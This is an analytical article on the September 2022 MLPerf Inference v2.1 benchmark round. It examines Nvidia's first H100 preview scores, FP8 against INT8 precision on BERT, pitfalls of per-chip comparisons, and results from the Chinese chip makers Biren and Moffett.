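# MLPerf Inference v2.1 (September 2022): the first Nvidia H100 results and the Chinese chip entrants

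## What the September 2022 round measured

MLPerf Inference is a set of speed tests for computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) models. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of technology companies and academic researchers, publishes new results about twice a year. Inference means running a trained model on new data, for example to recognise what is in a photograph or turn a recording into text. A separate MLPerf suite covers training, which is the process of making the model. Most of the machines in the tests rely on accelerators, which are chips that speed up AI calculations. The best-known kind is the graphics processor, or GPU.

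MLCommons released MLPerf Inference v2.1, its sixth set of inference results, on 8 September 2022, about a week after Nvidia disclosed new US limits on selling its best chips to China. The round included the first public measurements of Nvidia's H100 GPU and the first MLPerf scores from the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moffett. *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference* (MLCommons, 2022) reports about 5,300 performance results and 2,400 power measurements, 1.37 and 1.09 times the previous round's counts. Twenty-one organisations took part, including chip companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, server makers such as Dell and Inspur, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Microsoft, and a few small software firms.

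MLCommons does not run the tests itself. Each submitter tunes its own machine, runs the tests on it and sends in the results.

### The six tasks

The round had six data center tasks, each pairing one model with one set of test data. The details below come from *MLPerf Inference*, the MLCommons consortium's results page. The accuracy levels and time limits in the last two columns are important for interpreting the scores.

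| Model | What it does | Test data | Accuracy required, relative to the full-precision model | Time limit in the server scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Sorts pictures into categories | ImageNet photographs | 99% | 15 ms |
| RetinaNet | Finds and labels the objects in a picture | OpenImages photographs | 99% | 100 ms |
| 3D U-Net | Marks out organs and tumours in medical scans | KiTS 2019 kidney scans | 99% or 99.9% | None (offline only) |
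| RNN-T | Turns speech into text | LibriSpeech recordings under 15 seconds | 99% | 1,000 ms |
| BERT-Large | Answers questions about a passage of text | SQuAD v1.1 questions | 99% or 99.9% | 130 ms |
| DLRM | Predicts what a user will click on, for recommendations | A terabyte of click logs | 99% or 99.9% | 30 ms |

The new model in this round was RetinaNet, which replaced SSD-ResNet34, an object detector last used in version 2.0. Besides the data-center suite, there is an edge suite for smaller machines near the source of the data, such as in a shop or factory.

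The six model designs were three to ten years old in 2022, dating from between 2012 (RNN-T) and 2019 (DLRM). None was a chatbot-style model that composes its own text.

### From a task to a published score

To enter a server on BERT-Large, a company takes MLCommons's reference implementation, a working version of the model in ordinary code, and rewrites it to suit its own chip. It usually also converts the model's numbers from the original 32-bit format (FP32, or full precision) to a shorter one. Chips process 16-bit numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8) much faster, but the rounding introduces errors, and enough of them will turn right answers into wrong ones.

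The accuracy target limits how far a company can reduce numerical precision. Full-precision BERT-Large scores 90.874 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. A company's version must reach 99% of that score, or about 89.97, to qualify for BERT-99, and 99.9%, or about 90.78, for BERT-99.9. Although the two targets differ by less than a point, a chip that meets the lower one in 8 bits may need 16 bits to meet the higher one, so the same machine can run at quite different speeds at the two levels. Two BERT speeds are therefore comparable only if they were measured at the same level.

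The scenario is the pattern in which work reaches the machine. MLCommons requires two scenarios for BERT in a data center. In the offline scenario, the consortium's test program, LoadGen, sends all the data at the start (at least 24,576 samples), and the machine is scored only on throughput, measured in samples per second.

The server scenario resembles a busy website. LoadGen sends queries one at a time at random intervals, following a Poisson distribution, the usual mathematical model for independent arrivals. Some queries come in bunches, but 99% of the BERT answers must still arrive within 130 milliseconds. The score is the highest average arrival rate at which the machine meets that limit. A run must last at least 60 seconds and include at least 270,336 queries, so a machine that handles 1,000 queries a second must sustain that rate for about four and a half minutes.

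Server scores tend to be lower than offline scores because accelerators are most efficient on large batches of data, and a machine with a deadline can't wait for a batch to fill. The gap varies by chip and task. Sapeon, a South Korean chip company in its first round, reported 13,101 samples a second offline for one of its cards on ResNet-50 and 12,036 queries a second in the server scenario, which is 8% lower.

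A company can add a power measurement. MLCommons accepts only the power that the entire system draws at the wall during the test, and does not validate a chip's rated wattage or any other power figure that a vendor quotes next to the score.

After peer review, MLCommons publishes the results with links to the submitter's code and a description of the system. Engineers at rival firms can see how a score was produced, which is a good reason to trust MLPerf figures over a vendor's own charts. The figures are still best-case, however. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a buyer's guide to the latest round, warns that submitters tune their software for the test, while a customer's machine will probably run on stock settings. The results also leave out prices, so they can't show which system is the better buy.

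### Divisions and categories

All of this applies to the closed division, where submitters must run the same model as the reference implementation so that the hardware can be compared. In the open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one.

The distinction matters most for sparsity and pruning, related techniques that reduce computation by skipping or removing the parts of a network that contribute little. Nvidia's David Salvator told Russell (2022), in *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*, that such shortcuts can be valid but that the closed division bans them because "everybody has to do the same math." His reasoning is sound, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in the ban, since some of its smaller competitors sell sparsity as their main advantage.

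In the open division, the software company Neural Magic compressed BERT-Large from 1.3 gigabytes to about 10 megabytes while keeping more than 99% of its original accuracy. It reported that this raised throughput from roughly 10 samples a second to as many as 1,000 on a server with two ordinary Intel processors and no accelerator. If a chip company had posted the same hundredfold gain in the open division on new hardware, a reader who saw only the score could not have told how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from software.

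Version 2.1 also introduced a network division, for inference over a network. Alibaba made the first submission, using 32 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) across four machines. Together, the GPUs processed 107,060 BERT-99 queries a second.

Each system also carries an availability label, which is independent of its division. "Available" means that customers can buy all the components or rent them in the cloud. "Preview" is for products that are not yet on sale, and the submitter must be able to enter the system as available in the next round, about six months later. A third label covers research and internal systems. The H100 could therefore compete under closed-division rules while it was still a preview product.

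Preview scores can understate the finished product's performance, and outsiders can't yet buy the product to check them. Intel entered its Sapphire Rapids processor as a preview, and its AI products director, Jordan Plawner, told Russell that the company had tested final silicon with pre-production software. He expected the scores to improve before launch.

### Scores per chip

MLCommons publishes scores for whole systems, which may hold one accelerator or more than twenty. To compare chips, companies divide a system's total performance by the number of accelerators reported, a method Dell described in a footnote to its April 2022 results. Nvidia used the same calculation that month to claim a lead "across the board". It referred to per-accelerator performance again when it presented the H100 in a September blog post, which was quoted in SiliconANGLE's *MLCommons releases results of its latest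 MLPerf AI inference benchmark test* (2022). Per-accelerator performance is not an official MLPerf metric.

Per-chip scores can mislead when chips differ in size. Suppose server A has 4 large chips, server B has 16 small ones, and each server processes 8,000 samples a second. Suppose they also cost the same, take up the same space and use the same amount of electricity. A scores 2,000 per chip and B scores 500, but that fourfold difference only reflects the size of the chips, and a buyer has no reason to prefer either server.

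If 15 of the chips are taken out of server B, the remaining chip no longer has to share the server's main processor and memory, and it might reach 700 samples a second. The same chip would then have two per-chip scores, 500 and 700. A company that compared the higher score with that of a rival's fully loaded server would raise its own figure by 40% without improving the chip.

In this round, Qualcomm reported about 428,000 ResNet-50 inferences a second from a two-rack-unit server with 18 of its Cloud AI 100 cards. Lenovo reported just over 300,000 from a three-rack-unit server with eight A100s. Per card, however, the A100s were faster, at more than 37,000 inferences a second against about 24,000 for Qualcomm's cards. The comparison is rough because Lenovo did not name the scenario. Per-card throughput also doesn't account for power use, which Qualcomm designed its card to keep low.

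Dividing one system's result by another's is safest when both systems have the same number of chips, of similar size and power, and ran the same test in the same scenario. Otherwise, the ratio needs a description of the systems beside it.

### Who produced the 5,300 results

The round was a much narrower contest than the number of results suggests. Krai, a small firm that helps hardware companies prepare their MLPerf entries, submitted over 4,200 results under its own name, roughly four in every five. It put its overall share at 81% of the performance results and 97% of the power results, apparently including its work for Qualcomm, Dell, HPE and Lenovo. Krai's own submissions covered a range of edge platforms, and it credited the volume to its automated workflow.

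Krai counted more than 2,800 of its own results with power measurements, while MLCommons counted only 2,400 for the entire round. Perhaps the two were counting different things. Either way, the automation software that Krai and its partners used handled most of the results. OctoML, another participant, put the software's share at more than 80% of the performance results and more than 95% of the power results.

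Excluding Krai's 81%, about 1,000 results remained across both suites and all divisions. Many of those came from the same hardware. Nvidia counted 12 partners that submitted results on A100 systems, so with Nvidia itself, at least 13 of the 21 participants were running Nvidia chips. MLCommons had reported 20 organisations and just over 1,800 performance results in September 2021, so in one year the number of results almost tripled while the number of participants grew by one.

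In August 2024 MLCommons listed only 31 power results, from three systems, far fewer than in 2022. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the wider industry lost interest in measuring power, since nearly all of the 2022 power results had come through one firm's automation.

### The suite since 2022

MLCommons has replaced much of the 2022 suite. By spring 2024 it had added an image generator and two text-generating language models, one of them Meta's Llama 2 70B. Nvidia reported that the speech recogniser Whisper replaced RNN-T in the September 2025 round. The April 2026 additions included Wan 2.2, which generates video, and a third-generation DLRM, both listed in Nvidia's results table.

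The most recent round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with a record 30 organisations. Its models include DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 120B and the older Llama 2 70B, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Digital Matters adds Qwen3.6-27B and describes two new kinds of test. One times a chain of models that search a document collection and write an answer from it, and the other tests a coding agent working on a small local machine. GPT-OSS 120B has more than 300 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as BERT-Large, and its scores are in tokens (pieces of words) per second, so there is no sensible way to convert a 2022 BERT score into those terms.

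MLPerf still has the closed and open divisions and the preview label, which Nvidia used in version 6.1 for its Vera Rubin system. In *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, Rißka put Vera Rubin's advantage over the previous generation at up to 2.5 times in one comparison and 3.7 times in another. He also noted that each new chip is rated at 2,300 watts, compared with a maximum of 1,400 for the old one. Per rated watt, the gains are about 1.5 and 2.3 times.

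## The H100's preview results

Nvidia entered the H100 in the preview category, on test machines with a single H100 each. Silverton Consulting's *NVIDIA’s H100 vs A100, the good and bad news* describes a host with one small eight-core AMD processor. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* also mentions an H100 result from a machine with an Intel Xeon Silver 4314. The leading A100 systems were already on sale, and most had eight GPUs and two much larger processors. No eight-chip H100 server took part, so every comparison between the two generations uses per-chip figures.

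In its announcement, Nvidia claimed world records "on all workloads" and up to 4.5 times the performance of the previous generation. The records were per accelerator, and the single-H100 system was slower than an ordinary server with eight A100s.

The table below shows the offline scores for one GPU of each kind, in inferences per second. They come from Nvidia's press release, which Mujtaba reproduced in *NVIDIA Clean Sweeps MLPerf AI Benchmarks With Hopper H100 GPU*. The last column is the H100's score divided by the A100's.

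| Test | H100 | A100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 7,921 | 1,757 | 4.5 |
| DLRM | 695,298 | 314,992 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 81,292 | 41,893 | 1.9 |
| RNN-T | 22,885 | 13,341 | 1.7 |
| RetinaNet | 960 | 592 | 1.6 |
| 3D U-Net | 5 | 3 | about 1.4 to 1.7 |

Nvidia rounded the 3D U-Net scores to whole numbers, so from those scores alone, the ratio of the H100's speed to the A100's could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2. In one of the vendor statements Russell collected, the server maker H3C reported 13.04 samples a second from a machine with four A100s, or 3.26 per chip, which narrows the range to 1.4 to 1.7.

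The "up to 4.5x" figure applies to one of the six tests. On the other five, the H100 was on average about 1.8 times as fast as the A100.

### Why BERT stands apart

The BERT scores in the table are for the stricter accuracy level, BERT-99.9. Mujtaba's copy of the press release doesn't specify the level, but Mujtaba's later article, *NVIDIA Hopper H100 & L4 Ada GPUs Achieve Record-Breaking Performance*, links the 4.5-fold gain to "BERT 99.9%". The A100's scores also support this, since its score at the 99% level was nearly twice the 1,757 in the table.

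According to Nvidia's technical account, earlier chips had to run BERT in FP16 to meet the 99.9% accuracy target. The H100 met it in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100's hardware does not support. A GPU contains many copies of a building block called a streaming multiprocessor. In each clock cycle, one of these blocks in the H100 does twice as much matrix arithmetic as one in the A100 when both use the same number format. It does four times as much when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses FP16, as on BERT-99.9.

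Older chips could already run in INT8, but that wasn't good enough because of how INT8 spaces its values. It stores whole numbers from about −127 to 127 and multiplies them by a scale factor, so the values are evenly spaced. FP8 works more like scientific notation. The version that Nvidia used for BERT, E4M3, has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (which power of two the number is near) and three for the mantissa (which of eight evenly spaced points between that power and the next). The gaps between FP8 values therefore grow as the numbers get larger.

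Suppose the largest value in some layer of the network is 448, the largest number the FP8 format E4M3 can hold. INT8 has 127 positive steps to cover that range, so each step is about 3.5 wide. A value of 1 becomes 0, and a value of 5 becomes 3.5. E4M3 stores both exactly. E4M3 is less precise at the top of the range, where its steps are 32 wide: 430 becomes 416, while INT8 stores it almost exactly. FP8 loses less information when a layer has a few huge values and many small ones that matter, as some layers in transformer models like BERT do.

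Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed E4M3 in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, on behalf of Nvidia, Arm and Intel. They dropped the codes that floating-point formats normally reserve for infinity, which raised E4M3's maximum from 240 to 448. They also defined E5M2, which moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent. E5M2 reaches 57,344 but has only four values for each power of two, and they recommend it for the gradients computed during training.

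"FP8 Formats for Deep Learning" compares two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and INT8, on BERT-Large using post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model's numbers without further training. Each channel of the model's weights had its own scale factor, as did each layer's incoming data, and everything that entered a matrix multiplication was converted to 8 bits. On the same SQuAD questions that MLPerf uses, the 16-bit model had an F1 score of 90.87, the E4M3 version 90.94 and the INT8 version 89.65.

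E4M3 scores above both of MLPerf's thresholds (about 90.78 and 89.97). INT8 scores below both in this experiment, although submitters who used more careful methods got 8-bit integer versions above the lower one. The small increase with E4M3 is probably noise, as there is no obvious reason why rounding a model's numbers would improve it.

Nvidia's Transformer Engine combines hardware and software to choose a number format for each layer, using FP8 where accuracy holds up and FP16 where it does not. In the BERT submission, Nvidia ran every fully connected and matrix-multiplication layer of the encoder in FP8, so few choices remained. The submission's other optimizations, such as removing the padding that fills short passages up to a standard length, were existing BERT techniques that Nvidia extended to FP8, so they explain little of the gap between the chips.

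Quantization-aware training can also improve INT8's accuracy. Developers train the model further while simulating the rounding, so that it learns to tolerate the errors. The closed division doesn't allow retraining, but customers can do it, and one who reached the required accuracy with INT8 this way would benefit much less from switching to an H100. Nvidia acknowledges that the method recovers some of the lost accuracy, but argues that FP8 avoids the cost and effort of retraining.

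*FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) goes further and concludes that FP8 cannot replace INT8 in general. It found FP8 less accurate for most well-behaved networks and more accurate mainly in layers with large outliers, for which it recommends retraining or 16-bit activations. It also estimates that FP8 arithmetic units are 50% to 180% less efficient than INT8 ones. That inefficiency matters most to chip designers. H100 owners already have the FP8 circuits, which are very well suited to running BERT at 99.9% without retraining.

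### The same test at 99%

Most of the A100's disadvantage disappears on BERT-99, because the older chip can run in 8 bits too. AIwire (2022) reported 75,000 BERT tasks a second from an Inspur server with 24 A100s, or 3,125 per chip. The article doesn't state the accuracy level, but the improvement it gives over the previous round, 93.81%, matches the 93.8% that Inspur reported for BERT-99 offline, not the 96.7% it reported for BERT-99.9. Alibaba's network entry, explicitly for BERT-99, works out at about 3,350 tasks a second per A100.

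The H100's BERT-99 speed must be at least 7,921, since a model that meets the 99.9% accuracy target also meets the 99% target. That is about 2.4 to 2.5 times the two A100 figures. The comparison is rough because the A100s shared hosts or a network, while the H100 ran alone in its machine.

The server results are similar. Silverton Consulting put the single H100 at 7,593.54 queries a second and the best eight-A100 system, a liquid-cooled machine from the Chinese manufacturer Nettrix, at about 27,000. The A100 figure must be for BERT-99, because eight A100s reached only 13,967 queries a second at 99.9% even offline, and server scores are rarely higher than offline ones. Per chip, the H100 was 2.25 times as fast.

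The headline speedup is the product of two factors. The H100 runs the same kind of 8-bit workload roughly 2.4 times as fast as the A100, and the A100 loses another factor of roughly 1.9 because it has to fall back on 16 bits. Both are real advantages for the H100, but the second only helps customers who need the last fraction of a percent of accuracy and won't retrain the model.

### How outsiders read the scores

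In *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, written for the chip analysts TechInsights, Gwennap ranked the H100 first per chip on all six tests but judged that the data fell short of Nvidia's expectations. He also noted that there was no result from a DGX, Nvidia's own multi-GPU server, and that those systems had been delayed to the first quarter of 2023.

Silverton quotes a chip-to-chip speedup of up to six times over the A100 from Nvidia's announcement of the H100 earlier in 2022. That figure combines the fourfold gain from FP8 with the gains from more multiprocessors and a higher clock speed. By the same arithmetic, the H100 should have been up to three times as fast as the A100 when using the same number format. In the preview results, it was 4.5 times as fast on BERT, compared with the projected maximum of six, and between about 1.4 and 2.2 times as fast on the other tests, compared with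 a maximum of three.

Nvidia's engineers described some of the reasons peak figures are hard to reach. The H100's matrix units work so fast that the rest of the chip can barely supply them with data quickly enough, and even calculating memory addresses can delay them. The company had to write new low-level code to use the chip's features for moving data in the background. Some tests also include a lot of work besides matrix multiplication. RetinaNet, for example, proposes 120,087 boxes per picture with 264 class scores each, then sorts through them and discards the duplicates.

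Silverton's own verdict, "good but not that good", was less favorable than Gwennap's. It multiplied the single H100's scores by eight and compared them with the best eight-A100 systems, assuming that performance would scale perfectly. That assumption is fair for BERT, since eight A100s ran BERT-99.9 at 99.4% of eight times the speed of one. Silverton found about a twofold gain at most, but it didn't discuss the 99.9% accuracy level, where Nvidia's figure of 4.5 comes from. It also chose strong A100 systems for the comparison. Nettrix credited its liquid cooling with keeping the GPUs at their best clock speed, and Inspur ran its A100s at 500 watts.

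According to Silverton, the H100 lost one test, the server scenario for DLRM. Eight H100s would have handled a little over 2.5 million queries a second, about 4% fewer than the 2.6 million that the Nettrix and Inspur systems each handled. Even this small gap conflicts with Nvidia's claim to the highest per-accelerator performance on every workload in both scenarios.

Gwennap's ranking supports Nvidia, unless he was looking only at offline scores. Both accounts could also be accurate, because Silverton describes only the AMD-based H100 machine. If the Intel-based one did better on DLRM, Nvidia could have counted that score. The individual server scores in MLCommons's database would settle this, but the published accounts alone leave Nvidia's sweep in doubt for this one test.

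Silverton's figure is also odd because it implies about 315,000 DLRM queries a second per H100, less than half of the chip's offline score, whereas on BERT the H100 kept about 96% of its offline speed. Something other than arithmetic speed must have limited the chip on DLRM. Silverton ruled out memory size and the connection to the host, and suspected immature software. The eight-core host processor may also have limited it, although Silverton thought eight such hosts would roughly match the processors in the A100 servers.

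### After the H100 went on sale

The first additional evidence came from the November 2022 training round. In *Hopper Leads MLPerf Training Scores*, Byrne found the H100 between 7% and 160% faster than the A100, and about twice as fast on average in seven of the eight tests. Nvidia's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* led with a speedup of up to 6.7 times, but that compares the H100 with the first A100 results, which predate years of software improvements. Against the latest A100 results, Nvidia's maximum was 2.6 times, which matches Byrne's 160%.

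Observers had expected the H100's inference scores to rise as well. In version 3.0, published in April 2023, Nvidia entered its DGX H100 server as an available product. Nvidia's *Setting New Records in MLPerf Inference v3.0 with Full-Stack Optimizations for AI* reports up to 54% more performance per chip than in the preview. The Decoder's *MLPerf* lists gains of 54% on RetinaNet, 31% on 3D U-Net, 13% on ResNet-50 and 12% on BERT-99. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* gives the smallest gain as 7%, on recommendation, and notes that the numbers are Nvidia's own.

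RetinaNet improved the most, by 54%. It had shown the H100's smallest lead in the table above, apart perhaps from 3D U-Net. Nvidia had rewritten the step that sorts RetinaNet's boxes, making it 50% faster. For 3D U-Net, it began to process several pieces of a scan together instead of one at a time. Neither change was specific to the H100. The RetinaNet work raised throughput by 20% to 60% across all the products Nvidia submitted, so the H100's lead over the A100 grew by less than 54%. Nvidia credits software for the gains, but the chips had also moved from a small test machine into a finished server, and the published percentages don't separate the two effects.

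The 4.5-fold lead on BERT-99.9 held in version 3.0, and the lead in the server scenario rose from 3.9 to 4.0. But results from the software company Deci in the same round showed that the lead depended on the model. Deci's optimized model for the BERT task processed 13,377 samples a second on one A100, 1.7 times the H100's original score on the standard model, with slightly better accuracy. On an H100 it processed 17,584, only 1.3 times as many as on the A100, though Deci used the lower-power PCIe version of the H100.

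By August 2024 the H100 had become the baseline for Nvidia's next-generation B200. Nvidia introduced the B200 much as it had introduced the H100, with a single GPU in the preview category, and compared its performance with the per-chip performance of an eight-H100 server. On the language model Llama 2 70B, the B200 produced 10,756 tokens a second in the server scenario, or "up to 4x" the H100's rate.

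In April, XPU.pub (2025) reported that Nvidia had raised the H100's server score on that model by 44% since the August round, probably because it expected competition from AMD's MI325X. The H100 beat the AMD chip in the server scenario and lost to it offline. The B200's debut score was about 2.8 times the improved H100's score.

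## The Chinese chips' results

Like the H100, the BR104 from the Shanghai company Biren Technology beat the A100 under closed-division rules in September 2022, on both tests that Biren entered. Moffett, the other Chinese newcomer, reported a ResNet-50 score above the H100's, but it used an altered model in the open division, so its score can't be compared directly with the others.

### Biren and its two chips

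Veterans of Nvidia, Qualcomm and Alibaba founded Biren in 2019, according to TechPowerUp's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Technology Loses its Co-Founder*. By March 2021 it had raised about $730 million, according to eeNews Analog's *Chinese chiplet-based GPU claims performance record*. Unlike most Chinese AI chip companies, Biren wanted to compete directly with Nvidia by making a general-purpose GPU for training and inference in large data centers. At the chip's launch in August 2022, the founder, Zhang Wen, said that the first 20 customers he visited had all wanted a powerful Chinese chip, the news site Huanqiu reported.

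Biren designed one die, or piece of silicon, for two products. The BR104 has one die and comes on a card that plugs into an ordinary server, while the BR100 has two dies side by side in one package. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made the dies on its 7-nanometer process, the same generation as the A100's. The BR100's silicon covers 1,074 square millimeters, more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Biren had to split it. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because each manufacturing defect ruins a smaller piece. *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022), presented at the Hot Chips conference that August, claims 30% more performance and 20% better yield than a one-piece design.

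Most of the arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, small units that multiply matrices. Biren linked its tensor cores in groups of 16, and each group works as one large unit on 64-by-64 blocks of numbers. The chip uses each number in such a block 64 times after fetching it, compared with eight times in an 8-by-8 block, so moving data takes less time and energy. Hong, Biren's chief technology officer, put the efficiency gain at about 30%.

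ZOMI's lecture slides, *壁仞芯片剖析*, list the BR104's peak speed as 1,024 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) in INT8 and 512 in 16-bit floating point. The A100's peaks are 624 and 312, so the BR104's peak is 1.64 times as high in either format. Peak speed assumes that the arithmetic units never wait for data. At the launch, Biren claimed a lead of 1.4 to 1.6 times, covering both peak figures and tests on common models.

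### The BR104 against Nvidia's chips

Biren ran its tests on eight BR104 cards in an Inspur server, which ServeTheHome identifies as the NF5468M6. In a statement that Russell reproduced, the company reported offline scenario scores of about 424,600 samples a second on ResNet-50 and 22,100 on BERT-99.9. The table shows those scores divided by eight, alongside Nvidia's per-chip figures.

| Offline test | BR104 | A100 | H100 | BR104 relative to A100 | BR104 relative to H100 |
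|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53,100 | 41,893 | 81,292 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| BERT-99.9 | 2,760 | 1,757 | 7,921 | 1.57 | 0.35 |

The BERT result is near the top of the range Biren had claimed, and the ResNet-50 result is a little below the bottom. Lenovo's *Marching on with MLPerf breaking some records while attempting new ones* provides a closer comparison for ResNet-50. It reports 318,162 images a second from a server with eight A100s on plug-in cards, and Biren's eight cards were 33% faster.

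Gwennap called the BR104 the only chip besides the H100 to outperform the A100, and wrote that without the H100, Nvidia would have lost the industry lead to Biren on both tests. He was even more impressed by the BR104's 300-watt rating, which he described as lower than that of either Nvidia chip. It is lower than the 400-watt rating of the A100 module that Nvidia builds for its own GPU boards, but the 80-gigabyte plug-in A100 card that Lenovo used is also rated at 300 watts. Compared with that card, Biren's advantage per rated watt on ResNet-50 is the same 33%. These are maximum ratings, and the power that each server drew during the test may have been quite different.

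The BR104 did this with about 38 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100. Biren saved some transistors by leaving out features. Byrne and Demler note in *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* that the chip's cores can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but not for AI.

Biren's statement doesn't mention a number format, but BERT probably ran in 16 bits. The BR104 doesn't support FP8, and most BERT-99.9 entries use 16-bit or 32-bit formats, according to Dell Technologies' *The First MLPerf Inference v2.1 Performance Result on AMD EPYC CPU-Based PowerEdge*. The speed also fits, since the A100 ran this test in 16 bits and the BR104's 16-bit peak is 1.64 times as high, close to the measured speed ratio of 1.57. The BR104's INT8 peak is 3.3 times the A100's 16-bit peak, so if Biren had used INT8, it would have run its chip less than half as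 efficiently as Nvidia ran the A100.

The number format also helps explain why the BR104 trailed the H100 by so much more on BERT than on ResNet-50. Both chips could run ResNet-50 in 8 bits, but only the H100 could run BERT-99.9 that way.

It's less clear why the BR104's lead over the A100 was smaller on ResNet-50. The software may have been immature, or the host server may not have kept up with the cards. An image prepared for ResNet-50 takes about 150 kilobytes in 8-bit form, so the server had to supply the eight cards with roughly 64 gigabytes of images every second.

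The main weakness of the result is that Biren entered only two of the six tests. Both consist largely of the matrix arithmetic that the BR104's tensor cores are designed for. Biren had also given the chip special circuits for the table lookups in recommendation models, yet it didn't enter DLRM, the recommendation test. Perhaps the software wasn't ready or the scores were poor. Either way, two good results don't show that the BR104 was faster than the A100 at AI work in general.

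Biren was also comparing its card with an older chip. Nvidia had launched the A100 in 2020, while the BR104 was still with its first invited customers in August 2022. Byrne and Demler report that Biren expected its card to enter volume production in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *Chinese startup Biren Technology reveals details of first GPU chip BR100* (2022) reports that, as of 2 September, Biren had not confirmed when the BR100 would enter mass production. Biren's statement didn't give an availability category, but that timetable fits a preview product better than one on general sale. The statement also left out the server scenario, so the published lead over the A100 is for bulk processing and could be different for a service with a time limit.

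### Would the BR100 have beaten the H100?

The round included no BR100 results. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* concluded that the BR100 would beat the H100 at image classification if it was twice as fast as the smaller BR104. Doubling the BR104's ResNet-50 score supports this, giving about 106,000 images a second, 31% more than the H100's preview score. But doubling its BERT-99.9 score gives about 5,500 samples a second, 30% less than the H100's.

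It is reasonable to assume that the BR100 would be twice as fast as the BR104 in an offline test. Each of its two dies can work on its own pictures and has little data to exchange with the other, and the BR100 has exactly twice the BR104's peak speed and memory capacity. But Biren rates the BR100 at 550 watts, compared with 600 for a pair of BR104 cards, so each die might have to run slightly slower. Even so, the BR100 would need to be only 1.53 times as fast as the BR104 to match the H100's preview score on ResNet-50, and about 1.73 times as fast to match the H100's improved score of April 2023.

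Biren's own figures, in Hong and Xu's Hot Chips slides, show the BR100 with 2.5 times the A100's performance on ResNet-50, 2.8 times on BERT-Large and 2.4 to 2.7 times on three other models, averaging about 2.6. Doubling the BR104's official speedups over the A100 gives 2.5 for ResNet-50 and 3.1 for BERT-99.9, so Biren's figures look realistic, and even a bit low for BERT.

However, the slides don't give the accuracy level, number format or A100 software used in the comparison, so I wouldn't call that a confirmation.

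Huanqiu's account of the launch made a similar complaint, and its writer hoped to see the BR100 in MLPerf. ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads* reports that Biren said at the conference it had already submitted results. Those results were for the smaller chip.

### Moffett and sparsity

Moffett entered three accelerator cards in the open division and reported these offline scores, in samples per second:

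| Card | ResNet-50 | BERT-99.9 |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 31,679 | 1,219 |
| S10 | 65,593 | 2,536 |
| S30 | 95,784 | 3,837 |

The S30's ResNet-50 score was 18% higher than the H100's, and Moffett listed the card's peak power at only 250 watts. On BERT-99.9, the S30 reached a little less than half the H100's score.

Moffett's speed comes from sparsity. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so a weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to the total. Developers can set many of those weights to zero and retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Most chips gain little from this by default because they multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. Moffett designed its Antoum processor to skip the zeros and advertises support for 32-fold sparsity, which means keeping one weight in 32.

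If Moffett's version of ResNet-50 needed only an eighth of the usual multiplications, the S30 would have done as much arithmetic per second as a chip that processes about 12,000 pictures a second with the full model, less than a third of the A100's speed. Moffett didn't report how sparse its models were, so the real figure could be higher or lower. But the H100 ran the full model, so the S30's higher score on a lighter model doesn't show that the S30 is the faster chip.

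In the same division, Neural Magic achieved a hundredfold speedup on ordinary processors by altering the model. Nvidia's chips also benefit from altered models. With Deci's model, an A100 was about three and a half times as fast as the S30 on the BERT task.

Moffett's result could still be useful to a buyer who only wants to classify images. Dell Technologies explains that open-division entries must meet the target quality, so this buyer may not care how many multiplications the chip skipped. A buyer with a different model would first have to find out how many of that model's weights could be removed.

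### Chinese servers with Nvidia chips

Most of the Chinese companies in the round were testing American chips. Inspur took first place in 19 of the closed division's 30 tasks, according to AIwire's *Inspur Releases Latest MLPerf Benchmark Results* (2022). Eight of those wins came from its server with 24 A100s, which had three times as many GPUs as a typical competing server.

H3C (2022) claimed 61 first places, about twice the number of tasks that Inspur counted. It could exceed the number of tasks because it included wins over servers with the same configuration as its own. H3C's server with eight A100s processed 4,657 images a second on RetinaNet, or 582 per GPU, within 2% of Nvidia's figure. Nettrix also used A100s. Scores like these mainly measure Nvidia's chip, although server makers can improve the cooling, the layout and some of the software.

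Inspur also ran ResNet-50 and BERT on a server with four BR104s. In its statement, it called the performance "very good" but gave no figures. The entry shows that a second company could get Biren's cards working, although Inspur was hardly neutral, since it and Biren had announced a joint BR100 server in August.

Alibaba entered a different kind of Chinese-designed chip, the Yitian 710, an Arm-based general-purpose processor. In the open division, Alibaba reported that a model ran about 55 times as fast on the Yitian with Alibaba's software as without it. Both runs used the same hardware, so the figure measures the effect of the software and can't be used to compare the Yitian with other processors.

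### Chinese participation since 2022

By spring 2024, Biren and Moffett had both dropped out. AIwire (2024) lists the 23 organisations in version 4.0, and none is a Chinese chip designer. Alibaba, Inspur, H3C and Nettrix are also missing. The same is true of the version 5.0 list a year later (AIwire, 2025). These lists name only companies, so they don't entirely rule out a Chinese chip in another company's server, but Lenovo was the only major Chinese server maker on either list. Lenovo entered version 6.0 in April 2026 with Nvidia GPUs (Lenovo, 2026).

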